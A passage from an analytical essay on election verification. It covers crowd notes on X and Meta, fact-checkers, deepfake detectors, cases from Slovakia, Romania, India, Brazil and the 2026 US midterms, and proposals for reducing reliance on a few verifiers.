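According to the Oversight Board, a user who thinks one of Meta's crowd notes is inaccurate or distorts the post's meaning can't ask anyone to review it. Meta told the Board that it was exploring a way to request more ratings. Until Meta adds one, the only remedy is for contributors to change the note's score within two weeks of its appearance, before its status locks. During those two weeks, an organised group can also vote down a correct note. However, a wrong note does less harm than a wrong fact-check label because it doesn't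 reduce the post's distribution.

Detectors usually offer no way to appeal a verdict. Someone whose genuine photograph fails the test has to persuade the newsroom or platform that used the tool, and may never learn which tool it was. Anyone can challenge a chatbot's answer immediately, but the correction may not last. Grok corrected its error about the photograph from Gaza after users challenged it, but the next day it again said the photograph was from Yemen. People who had read only the first answer would not have seen the correction.

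## What elections have shown

Elections give verifiers a fixed deadline, because a correction cannot change a vote already cast. An appeal that takes five days is therefore useless in the last week of a campaign. Elections also recur, so researchers can compare who spotted a fake, who judged it, how long that took, how the correction reached voters, and what would have happened without that verifier.

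### Earlier cases, 2020 to 2024

Four research groups formed the Election Integrity Partnership before the American presidential election of 2020: the Stanford Internet Observatory, a centre at the University of Washington, the analysis firm Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. Their analysts opened a ticket for each suspect claim, researched it and alerted platforms to posts that seemed to break the platforms' rules. The partnership's final report, *The Long Fuse*, counts 639 tickets, most of them about attempts to discredit the vote. Platforms labelled, removed or put a warning over about 35% of the web addresses the partnership flagged.

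Voters could also get corrections from Rumor Control, a government website run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states secure their elections. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, recalls the site as quick and clear, because the agency was in touch with local officials and had the staff to publish their explanations. DiResta worked on the partnership at Stanford and so has a stake in how people remember that year. Donald Trump fired Chris Krebs, the agency's director, by tweet, and DiResta attributes the firing to the website.

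The partnership did not last. Republicans in Congress and several lawsuits accused it of helping the government to censor Americans. Its defenders could point out that platforms had ignored most of what it flagged. In June 2024 the Supreme Court found that the plaintiffs in the best-known case about government pressure on platforms lacked standing, so it never ruled on the accusation. By then Stanford's observatory had lost most of its staff, and it did no work on that year's election. The University of Washington team continued its own research, which provided some backup for judging claims, but it no longer had the shared queue of tickets.

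Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a fake audio clip appeared on Facebook in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk to a journalist about buying votes. Both denied it at once, and AFP's fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. But the clip came out during the pre-election silence, when Slovak law bars campaigning and limits what the media can report, and Meta's rule on manipulated media at the time covered video but not audio. Several people could say that the clip was fake, but it was hard for any of them to reach the voters who had heard it.

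In March 2024, ahead of India's general election, the Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group that includes many of the country's fact-checkers, opened a Deepfakes Analysis Unit. Anyone could forward a suspect clip to its WhatsApp tipline, which let the unit see material from private chats that people who monitor public posts miss. The unit ran clips through several detection tools and sent hard cases to outside laboratories and academics, so it had a backup for analyzing them. It had no backup for receiving clips, because Meta both supported the project and owned WhatsApp.

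Romania's 2024 presidential election, though it had little to do with synthetic media, shows how much damage a single deciding body can do or prevent. Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, won the first round on 24 November after a surge on TikTok. The Constitutional Court validated the result on 2 December. Four days later, two days before the run-off, it annulled the election after the president declassified intelligence documents describing a coordinated online campaign. Romanian law allows no appeal. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional lawyers, later advised that such a decision should not rest solely on classified intelligence, which outsiders cannot check. Romanians voted again the following May, so a mistaken annulment would have set the country back five months and deprived it of an elected president.

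### One fake video in October 2026

The American midterms of 3 November 2026 were the first nationwide vote since Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. On 20 October, an account on X posted a video in which a young man accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of sexually assaulting him when Talarico was his teacher. The account used the name of a real former pupil.

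Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) settled the matter the next day, mainly by phoning him. He said he wasn't the man in the video, that Talarico had never behaved improperly towards him, and that somebody had probably taken pictures from his Facebook page. Lead Stories also noted that the lips didn't quite match the sound, and ran the footage through Hive, which rated it more than 99% likely to be AI-generated.

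Archive links in the article show that Lead Stories saved a copy of the post at 16:54 UTC on 21 October and its last piece of evidence at 18:58, so gathering the evidence took about two hours. The video had been up since the day before, so most of the delay came before Lead Stories started checking.

Several organisations checked this fake. NewsGuard published its own investigation before Lead Stories finished, and PolitiFact reached the same verdict, which Ravitch (2026) reposted on a blog in *Politifact Rates Video Attacking Talarico as a Pedophile to be AI Fake*. If any one of these organisations had been missing, the public verdict would have been the same, perhaps a few hours later. Hive wasn't essential either, since the pupil's denial was better evidence than any score. Because the video's maker used a real person as the accuser, the checkers had someone to phone. If the accuser had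 been invented, they would have had only the software, the lip movements and a search for a pupil who didn't exist.

MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report, describes a second video, a fake newscast targeting Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate in Ohio. It misused the name and photograph of a former intern, who told the AP that the claims were "completely made up". X removed the original posts of both videos and suspended the accounts that posted them. Copies were still online on 27 October, a week after the Talarico video appeared, and some had hundreds of shares.

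By then the correction was of limited use to people who had seen the original. One of the posts about Talarico drew more than 1.3 million views, according to an NBC News report cited in Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). Unlike in earlier elections, a Lead Stories verdict could not put a label on matching copies on Facebook during the midterms.

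View counts also need careful reading because bots can inflate them. In early September a project called Bot Blocker, which tracks pro-Russian accounts, warned of AI-made clips in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher seemed to urge people not to vote for Democrats. Bot Blocker attributed the clips to a network known as Matryoshka. Bots supplied the views on such posts. Bloomberg found that the posts could gain 200,000 views in their first hour and then no more, and that almost nobody liked or reposted them.

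A fact-checker who picks claims by view count would waste time on clips that hardly any voter had seen, and this may be part of the purpose. In 2024 the Finnish company CheckFirst documented a campaign, apparently by the same network, that had emailed more than 800 newsrooms and fact-checkers to ask them to verify its own fakes. An attacker could overload fact-checkers with such requests, and could do so with the least effort just before an election, when they have the least time to spare.

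### Verdicts that nobody saw

After the Los Angeles mayoral primary of 2 June 2026, many sources disputed a claim of vote rigging, but attaching a correction to the posts on X depended on one system, Community Notes. A conservative influencer took a screenshot of the Associated Press website while it was updating its count, and posts then claimed that Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative candidate, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. Elon Musk, who owns X, helped spread the allegation. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials all disputed it, and fact-checkers quickly covered it. According to DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, users proposed fifty Community Notes to correct the claim, but none appeared.

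The screenshot was genuine, but the explanation was false. A fifty-first note would have made no difference, because all the notes had to pass the same raters, who could not agree on a fact that anyone could verify. The fifty notes therefore did not work as parallel parts, and β in the earlier formula was close to one.

X did no better nationally. NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the posts it checked with false claims about the midterms had no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), an AFP report of 21 October. Thirteen posts had one, so the sample must have held about 188. Sampling posts that NewsGuard had already judged false is a fair way to measure how many the notes miss, but it can't show how often the notes are right.

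NewsGuard also counted at least four false claims about the midterms by Musk, none of which carried a note. These four posts don't show favouritism, because if each had the same 93.1% chance of escaping a note as everybody else's, all four would escape about 75% of the time (0.931⁴). Musk's uncorrected claims could still reach his 241.5 million followers.

DiResta tried using an AI note-writer for election claims, approving each note before it went to the raters, but correct answers were hard to get. Many state and local government websites block bots, and officials often explain an incident in a Facebook or X post that the note-writer can't easily retrieve. It then has to wait for a reporter or fact-checker to publish the same explanation. On election day, officials are too busy running the vote to write much. The note-writer is therefore a limited backup for fact-checkers, since it relies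 on the same officials and often on the fact-checkers' own work.

DiResta also found that the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes belong to X. This supports the earlier inference that one operator ran most of the accounts that wrote half of X's visible notes in May. So during the campaign, the company whose owner was spreading false election claims also wrote a large share of the corrections. There is no evidence that its engineers altered the software to protect him, and human raters still had the final say. But a voter who distrusted him had a fair reason to want corrections from someone he didn't employ.

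Mantzarlis found that about a quarter of the notes that appeared on Meta's apps in the month before the vote were about American politics (1,669 of 6,519), or about 54 a day across Facebook, Instagram and Threads. An AI model sorted the notes, and Mantzarlis agreed with it nine times out of ten on a sample, so the total is approximate. Many of the notes weren't fact checks, so the number of actual corrections is smaller. Some notes did appear on posts by elected politicians, which Meta's paid fact-checkers could not rate, so the new system is an improvement for those posts.

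In August, Congressman Kevin Mullin and a group of 18 lawmakers had already written to Mark Zuckerberg about Meta's weaker election safeguards (Mullin, *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta’s Rollback of Election Safeguards*, 2026).

Chatbots were an uneven substitute for voters who turned to them. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), by someone who worked on the tests, reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. But most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even ones they had made themselves. A chatbot might therefore have given a good answer about a rumour of rigged voting machines but a useless one about the Talarico video.

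### Who says where a fake came from

In an election, voters and governments want to know who made a fake video as well as whether it is fake, but far fewer people can identify the maker than can tell that the video is fake.

In October 2024 a video appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up postal votes for Trump. The county's election board said the same day that the envelopes and ballots weren't its own. A day later the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence publicly blamed Russia for the video. The board knew what its own ballots looked like, so it had evidence that no outside fact-checker could match, and the federal agencies had intelligence that the board lacked.

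In 2026 there was no official federal statement about the Russian videos aimed at Talarico and Brown. CISA had publicly identified Russian videos in past elections, but it did not answer the Associated Press's questions about these. The closest thing to an official statement came from Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, who sit on the intelligence committees and described a classified report to Politico. They said Russia might also target Republicans who support Ukraine, but both are Democrats and the videos attacked Democrats, so a Republican voter could easily discount what they said.

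Researchers outside government filled much of the gap. Graphika, the security company Alethea and Clemson University linked the Talarico video to Storm-1516, a Russian operation with ties to military intelligence. Reporters most often call Darren Linvill of Clemson. The Associated Press relied on him for the link to Storm-1516, and on Hany Farid, now at Dartmouth College, for the judgment that the videos probably involved AI. Linvill also explained to the press how an Iranian operation had worked, and in 2024 he and a colleague, Smith, described Storm-1516's methods for Poynter.

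Linvill's prominence doesn't prove that nobody else could do the job, because reporters go back to sources who are skilled and easy to reach. Graphika and Alethea would still exist if Clemson closed its lab, but both are companies that serve clients and have no duty to publish. Three news stories that trace a video to Russia may well all be based on one professor's opinion.

In the Iranian case, the single verifier was OpenAI. Operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, Ahmed reports. Editors accepted the articles as genuine. OpenAI was able to catch the scheme because the operatives had used its product, and no outsider could have searched ChatGPT's accounts in its place. The title of Newton (2026), *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*, indicates that the leading AI companies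 expanded this kind of work for the midterms, but each company can watch only its own users. No company watches an operation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

### Brazil's electoral court

In Brazil, the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs national elections, writes the rules for campaign advertising and judges complaints about violations. According to *Eleições 2026* (Peixoto, 2026), the court entered the 2026 campaign with specific rules on AI, including a ban on deepfakes.

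A court order avoids the problem that defeated the fifty notes in Los Angeles, because it binds a platform whether or not its users agree. In 2022 the TSE gave platforms two hours to obey a removal order, and one hour around voting day. It also allowed its president to extend a ruling to identical posts elsewhere. Like Meta's matching software, this power speeds up removal but also repeats any mistake in the original decision across the matching posts.

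The court was still deciding what its ban meant during the 2026 campaign. Its judges met behind closed doors on 18 August to agree on an approach before deciding the first cases, and made no official statement afterwards, according to Richter (2026), in *TSE debate combate a deepfake nas eleições*. On 1 September, about a month before the first round of voting, the court considered the question in a judgment that could affect more than 50 lawsuits. *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) describes lawsuits involving videos that simulated a politician's support and opinion polls that didn't exist. A single ruling saves a great deal of time and treats candidates alike, but a mistake in it would be repeated across those cases in the last weeks of the campaign.

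Some safeguards limit the TSE's ability to act alone. Regional electoral courts hear many complaints first, and losing parties can take constitutional questions to the Supreme Court. Appeal to the Supreme Court is a weaker safeguard than it looks, since three of the TSE's seven judges come from that court. In August the TSE also created a council of specialists from ten fields to advise its president on disinformation and AI, according to TSE (2026), but the president can ignore the council's advice.

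The court also depends on the companies to carry out its orders. TSE's *Eleições 2026* (2026) reports that the court signed agreements with the platforms in July and that its president, Kassio Nunes Marques, called for a clear division of responsibilities between them. Meta's professional fact-checkers were still working in Brazil. A Brazilian voter could therefore get a correction through a court, a fact-checker's label or the press, while an American voter on Facebook could get one through the press or a crowd note.

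The cases compare as follows.

| Case | Who judged | How the verdict reached voters | Had a backup | Had none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020 | Four research groups | Platforms, Rumor Control, press | Judging | Shared ticket queue |
| Slovakia, 2023 | AFP | Denials and an article during pre-election silence | Judging | Rules that covered audio on Facebook |
| India, 2024 | One desk with outside laboratories | Replies to tips, partner fact-checkers | Judging of hard cases | Intake through WhatsApp |
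| Romania, 2024 | Constitutional Court | A binding ruling | Nothing | Judging and appeal |
| Los Angeles, June 2026 | Officials, press, fact-checkers | Press; no visible note on X | Judging | Agreement among X's raters |
| US midterms, 2026 (Talarico video) | Lead Stories, NewsGuard, PolitiFact | Their websites, press, removal by X | Judging and tracing | Removal from X |
| Brazil, 2026 | Electoral courts | Binding orders to platforms, press | Lower courts, fact-checkers | Final reading of the deepfake ban |

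Judging has a backup in almost every row of the table, and in the remaining rows a court does the judging. Most of the gaps are in how suspect items come in and how verdicts go out. A country that trained another hundred fact-checkers would be strengthening judging, which is already the strongest step.

### How much synthetic media has mattered

There is a good case that synthetic media has had little effect on elections so far, which would make all of this less urgent.

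The best-known argument that better fakes add little to election misinformation comes from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists who in late 2024 reviewed 78 election deepfakes from a database compiled by *WIRED* magazine. They found no intention to deceive in 39 of them. Some were uses that most people would welcome, as when journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to read the news so that the government couldn't identify and punish them. For the deceptive half, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that the same deception would have been cheap without AI, because an impersonator, ordinary editing software or a real clip with a false caption would usually have worked as well. They concluded that the problem is demand for misinformation, since people accept weak fakes that suit what they already believe.

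Other evidence from that year supports this. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the major elections of 2024. PolitiFact said that AI "did not play an outsized role" in spreading misinformation about the American election. Even Storm-1516 relied little on AI. The network staged videos with actors and published them on invented news sites such as "KBSF San Francisco News". Linvill and Smith told Poynter that a handful of people could finish a whole operation in a couple of days.

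Slovakia is the strongest apparent counterexample, but it is a weak one. Robert Fico's party, Smer, beat Progressive Slovakia by 22.9% to 18.0%. To account for that gap, the deepfake would have had to move about 2.5% of all voters directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer within two days. That isn't impossible, and some exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia ahead. But Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued in a 2024 study that observers had blamed the deepfake for a result with older causes, including widespread distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia.

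These figures are two years old and may not hold for 2026, because AI video has improved enormously since. PolitiFact describes the growing use of AI in political advertising as a shift from 2024. Some campaigns use it openly. In March 2026 the Senate Republicans' campaign committee published an advert in which an AI copy of Talarico spoke to the camera for more than a minute, reading posts the real Talarico had written, according to Dale in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*. No verifier needed to find out who had made it, and a fact-checker could say little more than that the words were real and the performance wasn't. In June Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, posted an image of what looked like a female Talarico. According to Google's Gemini, Google AI had edited or generated most or all of it.

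Storm-1516 has gone from hiring actors to generating a witness. On one reading, this is what Kapoor and Narayanan would expect, since the network told the same sort of lie in 2024 and an actor could have made the accusation against Talarico. But their argument is about how persuasive one fake is, and it deals less with the number of fakes. If a witness costs almost nothing, a network can produce fifty and see which one spreads, and fact-checkers then have fifty to check. Their backlog would grow before any effect on votes appeared.

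It didn't obviously show up in the 2026 elections either. A week before the midterms, Newton published a column headlined "The AI election that wasn't".

### What a quiet election can mean

When an election passes without a visible disaster, voters may have dismissed the fakes, verifiers may have caught the dangerous ones in time, or the harmful ones may have gone unnoticed. The number of known fakes looks much the same in all three cases.

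The evidence of low harm comes from the verifiers themselves. Meta's figure of less than 1% describes the posts that its fact-checkers chose and recognised. *WIRED*'s 78 cases are those that journalists heard about, in a year when dozens of countries voted. If detectors and people miss many convincing fakes, as the tests on crisis videos suggest, then both figures are too low, and nobody knows by how much. This doesn't refute Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, because their point about cheap alternatives doesn't depend on the count.

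Ecologists have the same problem with fish in a lake, and their method helps here. Suppose one checker finds n₁ fakes, another, working separately, finds n₂, and m fakes appear on both lists. The share of the first checker's fakes that the second also found, m/n₁, is an estimate of the second's catch rate, n₂/N, where N is the true total. Rearranging gives

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If two checkers find 60 and 50 fakes with 30 in common, the estimated total is about 100. Together they have found 80 and missed about 20. If only five are in common, the estimated total is about 600, of which they have found 105 and missed nearly 500. Newspapers would report a modest number of fakes in both elections. Readers would need to know the overlap to tell the two apart, and it is rarely published.

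NewsGuard's study of the midterms is a rough version of this test. X's notes had reached 6.9% of the false posts on NewsGuard's list, so if the list was a fair sample, they caught about one false election post in 14. The true share is probably lower, because checkers tend to find the same conspicuous fakes, which makes the overlap between their lists too large and the estimated total too small. The estimate also excludes material in private chats.

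Measuring an effect on votes is harder than counting fakes. Suppose a tenth of the electorate sees a fake and one in a hundred of those people switches sides because of it. The gap between the candidates then changes by 0.2 percentage points. A poll of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about three points either way, would not detect that change. The Alan Turing Institute faced this problem when it reviewed the 2024 American election. It found no evidence that AI-enabled disinformation had measurably affected the result, and attributed this mainly to a lack of data on how such content changes what voters do.

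A shift too small for a poll to detect would change only a very close result, which is fairly reassuring. It is less reassuring when a fake sends people to the wrong polling place in one district, or appears two days before the vote in a country with a pre-election silence rule and a single fact-checker. Among the known cases, no deepfake has been shown to have decided an election. In several, including ones in Slovakia and Los Angeles, a correction existed but most of the people who needed it probably never saw it.

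## Ways to reduce dependence on a few verifiers

The obvious remedy for a verifier with no backup is to add a second, but the second may be less accurate. Computer scientists disagree about how far variety makes up for lower accuracy. They have mostly debated this in the context of hiring, where many firms may buy the same software to rank applicants, which they call algorithmic monoculture.

### One accurate system or several weaker ones

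In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each have one job to fill. Each firm can rely on its own judges or buy a ranking from a vendor whose software is more accurate but gives every customer the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions that some standard models of ranking errors meet, both firms can prefer the vendor's software and still make worse hires in total than if both had used their own judges.

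They explain this using the example of a committee with two posts to fill. It ranks the applicants and hires the top one. For the second post, it can hire the runner-up or rank the remaining applicants again the next day. If the first ranking contained a mistake, the runner-up may have been ranked too high, and a new ranking gives the committee another chance to avoid that mistake.

An invented example shows the effect in numbers. Three people apply, two of them strong and one weak.

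| Who ranks the applicants | Weak applicant first | Weak applicant second | Weak applicant last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own judges | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| The vendor's software | 0% | 55% | 45% |

If both firms buy the software, they hire the top two names on the same list, and the weak applicant gets a job 55% of the time. If both use their own judges, the firm that goes first hires the weak applicant 20% of the time. Otherwise the other firm chooses between the weak applicant and the remaining strong one, and its judges choose wrong 40% of the time. The weak applicant therefore gets a job 52% of the time (20% + 80% × 40%). Yet neither firm has a reason to give up the software, because against a rival that uses it, a firm hires the weak applicant 27.5% of the time with the software and 30% with its own judges.

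The loss in this example is small, as Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. Raghavan wrote both papers, and the later one partly defends relying on one system. Critics often object that an applicant rejected by the shared software will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that with three applicants and two jobs, one person misses out whatever the firms use. If nobody knows anything about the rankings, each applicant's chance of being that person is one in three either way. They add that a single system could average all the separate judgments. In their simulations with 1,000 applicants, this averaging produced the best hires, separate systems came a close second, and one ordinary shared system came last. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes, for the hiring market it models, that monoculture seems to pose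 no grave risk to overall welfare.

The reply about shutting people out depends on a fixed number of jobs, but any number of files can be judged genuine. Suppose a photographer offers a genuine picture to ten newsrooms, each using a detector that wrongly flags 5% of genuine files. If all ten use the same detector, the chance that every newsroom rejects the picture is 5%. If they use ten detectors with unrelated errors, it is about one in ten trillion. Hedden and Raghavan concede the point for film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor. The objection they reject for hiring is therefore a strong one for verification.

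Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument applies better to choosing what to check than to the checking itself. Fact-checkers with limited time, like firms that each have one job to fill, pick a few items from a long list. If they all follow one platform's priorities, they share its mistakes about what matters. A second set of priorities can improve the overall selection even if it is somewhat less accurate.

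A system that always picks what looks best gets no evidence about the options it passes over. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, people who share one record of past results are more likely to misjudge which of two options is better than groups who keep separate records. On X, the model that screens posts for the Community Writer learned from past notes. If it discards a type of post that deserves notes, few notes will appear on such posts, and the model will get little evidence of its error. Volunteers who choose for themselves which posts to write notes on are therefore worth keeping, even if the software chooses better on average.

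Averaging many systems into one is less promising here than in the simulations. Someone still has to pay for all the separate judgments, as Hedden and Raghavan admit, and the software that combines them can fail on its own, as it did in Singh and colleagues' detector system.

### Joining crowd notes to fact-checkers

Augenstein and colleagues call the choice between crowd notes and professional fact-checkers a false dichotomy, and on Meta's platforms the two apply to different content. Notes can go on politicians' posts, which fact-checkers aren't allowed to rate. Notes can't go on advertisements, but Meta may refuse to run an advert that fact-checkers have rated False. Running both fills some gaps but means paying for both.

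*Public comment by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network on community notes* (2025) proposes a "fast lane" for certified fact-checkers in community notes, because their agreement rule can hold back a correct note that favours one side. It lists three possible forms of the fast lane, which carry very different risks.

- The platform could publish fact-checkers' notes automatically. This would be fastest, but a wrong note would appear without anybody outside the profession having approved it. It would also make a certificate more valuable to anyone who wanted to capture the certifier.
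- Fact-checkers' ratings could count for more than other people's. Volunteers could still block a note, so the gain in speed would be smaller, and probably smallest on the divisive subjects where notes most often stall.
- Fact-checkers could check one another's notes. If each organisation is wrong about one item in 200, and their errors are unrelated, two of them will both be wrong about one in 40,000. The cost is a second organisation's time, in a profession where most organisations have ten or fewer full-time staff.

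There is some evidence that raters would accept this. *Faster, trusted, and more useful* (2025), a study by the Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es, found that one in every 27 notes proposed on X linked to an accredited fact-checker, which made fact-checkers the third most cited source. The study counted all fact-checkers as one source, whereas Purnell's later ranking listed each site separately. According to the EFCSN's *The Great Retreat* (2026), notes that cite EFCSN members are twice as likely to win agreement. That may partly be because careful writers cite better sources, and both organisations have an interest in showing that fact-checkers are useful. No platform has published a trial of the fast lane.

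Full Fact (2025) suggests a narrower version, in which experts handle critical threats such as riots and the usual rule applies otherwise. This takes less power from the crowd, though somebody has to decide when a threat is critical. Full Fact also proposes "Super Notes", in which AI would merge all the unpublished notes on a subject into one. Merging would help the 54% of waiting notes on X that had fewer than ten ratings, because raters would no longer divide their effort among many similar drafts. It would help much less with the fifty notes in Los Angeles, where raters disagreed about the facts.

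An easier step would let fact-checkers influence only the order in which raters see notes. Meta told the Oversight Board that it ranks notes awaiting ratings mainly by how recent they are and how many people have viewed the post, and that it cannot mark a post as urgent. Full Fact already ranks claims by urgency. On a typical day its software cuts more than 200,000 claims to about 30, and a model then estimates which could do the most harm. If Meta's raters first saw notes on posts making such claims, they would still decide what appears, and a captured fact-checker could only waste their time.

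Hybrid designs should also copy notes to matching posts. EFCSN (2026) contrasts the 900 notes that became visible in the first six months of Meta's American programme with about 35 million Facebook posts that carried fact-check labels in the EU over a similar period. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because software copied most of those labels from far fewer articles. At the 140 posts per article that Meta reported for late 2025, 900 notes would cover 126,000 posts, still a small fraction of 35 million. Matching therefore explains part of the gap, and the low number of notes explains the rest.

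### Money from more than one source

Fact-checkers that depend on Meta need other income soon, since the company cut their pay by about 25% for 2026, according to the EFCSN's *Recurrent and prominent systemic risks in the EU* (2026). But grants from different sources can come from the same company. Google and YouTube committed about $13.2 million to the Global Fact Check Fund, and Google also committed €25 million to the European Media and Information Fund and gave money to individual organisations. A fact-checker with money from all three sources would have depended mainly on Google. Google did not renew its support for the Global Fact Check Fund in 2025, has decided against renewing its commitment to the European fund, and has reduced its smaller grants.

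The EFCSN first proposed an Independent Information Integrity Fund in *Information integrity as a key objective of the European Democracy Shield* (2025). The EU would provide the first money, and member states, companies and foundations could add to it. A board of funders and elected representatives of the field would oversee the fund, a smaller executive board would choose grants with advice from independent experts, and a network such as the EFCSN would manage the money. Unlike most project grants, these grants would cover running costs.

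The fund would protect fact-checkers if one donor withdrew, because the others could keep paying, but it would itself be a large new funder. A fact-checker with 60% of its income from the fund and the rest from four equal grants would have an effective number of funders of 2.5, only slightly better than the 1.5 of one with 80% from Meta. Governments would have a say in the fund's oversight, and the EFCSN, which already certifies fact-checkers and lobbies for them, would also pay them. The EU co-funds the EFCSN too. Elected seats and outside reviewers are sensible protection against favouritism, but they don't help if the EU loses interest.

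Staggered grants would limit how many recipients could lose funding at once. The EFCSN asks for grants of three to five years for other media support. If a fund gave four-year grants and a quarter of them ended each year, a hostile new majority could cut off only a quarter of the recipients in its first year. By contrast, many of Meta's contracts run out in the same month, December 2026.

An endowment, a sum that an organisation invests to fund its work, is the strongest protection because the donor can't take it back, but it is expensive. An organisation that spends 4% of its endowment a year needs $12.5 million to cover a budget of $500,000, and three-quarters of the fact-checkers in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey have budgets below $500,000. The donor could instead use the $12.5 million to pay the organisation's full costs for 25 years, so an endowment makes sense mainly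 for donors who don't trust their successors to keep paying.

Shared services cost fact-checking organisations less and leave each one free to reach its own verdicts. The European Commission has awarded €5 million to a network that the EFCSN will run with seven partners, according to Digital Watch's *Commission invests in fact-checking to combat disinformation*. The network will offer legal, psychological and cybersecurity support, and a repository of fact-checks in all the EU's languages. The EFCSN also planned to build a central database in 2026 that platforms and AI companies could use. Such a database would make it easier to reuse a verdict across platforms, which is hard today, but it would spread errors just as easily. Each entry therefore needs a named author and a way to withdraw it everywhere.

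### Busy raters and busy desks

Crowd-note software could limit how much the most active raters count. A daily cap on ratings would have reduced the influence of the ten people whose removal reduced X's helpful notes by 3%. But about a fifth of raters supply four-fifths of the ratings, so a strict cap would leave many notes with too few ratings. In the simplified formula for note scores, a balanced note that lost three of its ten ratings would drop from 0.42 to 0.39 and stay hidden. A cap would also do little against an organised group with thousands of accounts, since each account would need to submit only a few ratings. Anyone could test a cap on X's public data before X adopted one. Recruiting more raters would also reduce dependence on the most active ones, without discarding any ratings.

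Fact-checkers could lend one another staff during a surge. The desk in the earlier example ended a three-day surge 120 items behind. Nine similar desks with ordinary workloads could each spare enough staff time to check four items a day. Over the three days they would check 108 items, reducing the backlog to 12.

Verification desks in different countries can lend each other staff when a local event, such as a riot, overloads one of them. This doesn't work in a war that overloads every desk at once, and desks that are helping have no spare capacity if their own workload rises. Staff in another country can find the original of a recycled video, but they may not speak the language or know whom to phone. The arrangement is cheap because nobody has to employ idle staff. The main difficulty is preparation, since organisations need common methods and an agreement on who signs the verdict.

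### Testing the tools and the system

A second detector helps only if it catches what the first one misses. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies whether one dataset can yield several classifiers that rarely all fail on the same item. Retraining on the same data from a different random start can fix failures caused by chance in training, but not failures caused by a gap in the data.

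If a certain type of fake makes up one in 1,000 of the files a developer could collect, a sample of 1,000 files has a 37% chance of containing none, and every detector trained on that sample will lack examples of it. With 5,000 files, the chance falls below 1%. A newsroom network with money for a backup detector should therefore probably spend it on fresh training files rather than on another model trained on an old public collection. Fresh files still won't include output from generators that don't exist yet.

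Independent tests could show buyers which detectors fail together, but testers need to account for how difficult each file is. Two detectors that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of files by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If half the files are so easy that both detectors always get them right, and each detector is right on 80% of the hard ones, each is still right 90% of the time overall, but chance agreement rises to 84%. A tester who ignores difficulty would mistake the extra two points for a sign of a shared flaw.

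*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) found this effect in the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 exam questions. Most of the apparent excess agreement shrank, and some of it reversed, once the analysis allowed for some questions being harder than others. The opposite mistake is also possible. When the analysis included only OpenAI's models, their shared errors seemed to result from hard questions, and the models' similarity became visible only after other companies' models were added. A fair test of detectors should therefore include very different types of tool.

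A newsroom can avoid much of this difficulty because it mainly needs to know how many fakes get past every tool it owns, which can be counted without a theory of chance. Testers can provide that count by publishing each detector's verdict on each file, as Deshmukh and colleagues did for 100 images. Good tests are expensive to maintain because companies can train on any published files, so testers need to keep some files secret and replace them often.

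Anyone can inspect an open detection tool, repair it, or keep running it after its maker goes bankrupt. But forgers can also freely test their fakes against it, as they can with an unrestricted watermark reader. Newsrooms would do better to combine an open tool with a private one than to rely on either alone.

Platforms could also run removal tests on last year's labels and publish the results. Nudo and colleagues did this for X from outside, but no outsider can do it for Meta's fact-checking programme. A platform could also run a live drill, switching off one part of its verification system for a day to see whether other people take over the work. Some false posts would go unlabelled that day. Publishing the names of the most important participants would give attackers a list of targets, so the results should describe groups rather than people.

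Adversarial testing of Meta's crowd notes is the closest current proposal to a drill. The Oversight Board wants Meta to attack its own safeguards for contributors' identities before launching notes in repressive countries, and to publish the results of its tests in each new market. Meta told the Board that it had not yet detected any organised manipulation of its notes, but this is reassuring only if its methods can detect such manipulation.

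### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of AI generators to put a machine-readable mark in synthetic audio, images, video and text. Systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that date, and older ones had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The EU gave older systems the extra months in an amending regulation published on 24 July, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026), a Polish news article, reported on 2 December that the marking duties had taken effect.

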